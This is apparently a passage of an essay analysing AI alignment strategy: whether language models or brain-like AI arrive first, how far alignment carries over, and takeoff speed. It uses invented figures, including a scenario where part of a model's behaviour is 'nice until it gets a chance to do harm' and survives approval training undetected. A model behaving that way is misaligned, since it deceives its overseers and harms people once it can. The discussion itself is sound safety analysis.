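The human brain is evidence that another way of learning exists, but not that anyone will find it before language models have settled the outcome. Byrnes claims that language models can't reach superintelligence, but gives no argument for this in these essays. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. If language models became superintelligent within five years, their alignment could matter more than the alignment of any later AI. Byrnes answers that they would invent the more dangerous kind of AI anyway, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people. He adds that developers could probably make language models that capable only by relying much more on reinforcement learning, which would remove the reason present models are fairly well behaved.

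Language models could still help with the second transition by doing research in advance. Byrnes is trying to work out how the brain makes people care about each other, and guesses that the genome does it with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. People can study this before anyone builds a brain-like AI. In 2025 he doubted that language models were competent enough to make a huge difference. They have improved since, but the AI systems that did research in Chen and colleagues' study succeeded when working on failures that people could already measure. Nobody can yet run a similar test on a brain-like AI's reward function, because no such AI exists.

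### How long a start survives competition

Competition could also turn every kind of AI into agents within months, so that it wouldn't matter which kind came first. Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools applies to predictors too. Byrnes says that all language models were pure text predictors until around 2022. By mid-2025, developers had added training on human approval and then training that rewards success at tasks a computer can check. Language models were therefore pure predictors for years, but that stage ended before they could do much alignment research.

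Byrnes thinks the extra training also changes how well behaved the models are. Suppose that after learning to predict text, a model's behaviour is 45% reliably nice, 5% nice until it gets a chance to do harm, and 50% erratic. Training on approval removes the erratic part, leaving 90% reliably nice and 10% nice until it can do harm. The ratio between them doesn't change because they look the same to the people giving approval. Training that rewards success by any means then increases the harmful share. These percentages are invented, and Byrnes's own version is a diagram he calls oversimplified, but they illustrate how a model's behaviour can get worse without anyone choosing a new kind of AI.

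Even with competition, a company could keep the original predictor, a copy of a new model from before its later training, and use it for alignment research. The copy would be safer but much less efficient. In an example that Byrnes admits is partly made up, a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a difficult proof after learning to predict text and 30% after all its later training, so the predictor would need about 1,000 attempts per proof and the finished model about three.

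A company might pay for a thousand attempts at a mathematical proof, because a computer can pick out the correct one, but nobody could reliably find the one good safety argument among a thousand.

This problem affects a safeguard such as Scientist AI less, because it only has to judge what agents propose to do and so can be useful in a world full of them. But it can't restrain an agent whose owner doesn't use it, and if brain-like AI needs as little computing power as Byrnes thinks, tens of thousands of people or groups could build an agent.

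### When extra help makes things worse

A weakly agentic system that is good at research can also help people build agents. Suppose people have 24 months before coherent agents become too capable to correct, and that such a system makes alignment research twice as fast and agent development three times as fast. The window shrinks to eight months, in which people do 16 months' worth of alignment work instead of the 24 they would have done without the system.

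A company could try to avoid this by refusing to answer questions about training more capable agents, or by using the predictor mainly as a safeguard. But Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to speed up science in general and to help build superintelligence safely, and the same knowledge could help a less careful developer. Emulation research has a similar problem, because it may lead to neuromorphic AI before it leads to emulations.

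Starting with a more useful AI can therefore lead to a worse outcome. For example, a text predictor that is excellent at programming but poor at evaluating safety arguments could leave people worse off than a weaker one that is equally good at both.

### Takeoff speed and carry-over

How much the start matters depends mainly on whether early alignment carries over to later systems and whether people have time to use the help they get. Let *c* be the chance that alignment carries over. Compare a better start with a worse one:

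benefit of the better start = *c* × *A* + (1 − *c*) × *R*

*A* is how much the better start raises the chance that early systems are aligned. *R* is how much its research raises the chance that people can align later systems from scratch. Suppose *A* is 40 percentage points. Suppose *R* is 20 points in a slow takeoff, when people have time to use the research, but only 2 points in a fast one.

| Chance that alignment carries over | Benefit in a slow takeoff | Benefit in a fast takeoff |
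|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 points | 30.5 points |
| 25% | 25 points | 11.5 points |
| 0% | 20 points | 2 points |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If alignment usually carries over, the first kind of AI matters a great deal at any takeoff speed, because later systems inherit what early developers got right or wrong. It could matter even more in a fast takeoff, because people would have no time to replace a bad first kind. In a slow takeoff, they might notice the problem and switch to another kind, which would make *A* smaller.

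If alignment rarely carries over to later systems, how much the first kind of AI matters depends on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, it is still important as a source of research, provided the research applies to later systems. In a fast takeoff, it makes little difference. It may make none if the dangerous systems also come from an unrelated approach, as Byrnes expects, because aligning language models would then be a separate problem from aligning those systems.

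The better start can also do harm if it helps the developers of agents more than it helps alignment researchers. Suppose this makes *R* minus 10 points. If alignment never carries over, choosing the start that looked safer lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 points. Alignment would have to carry over at least a fifth of the time to offset this harm.
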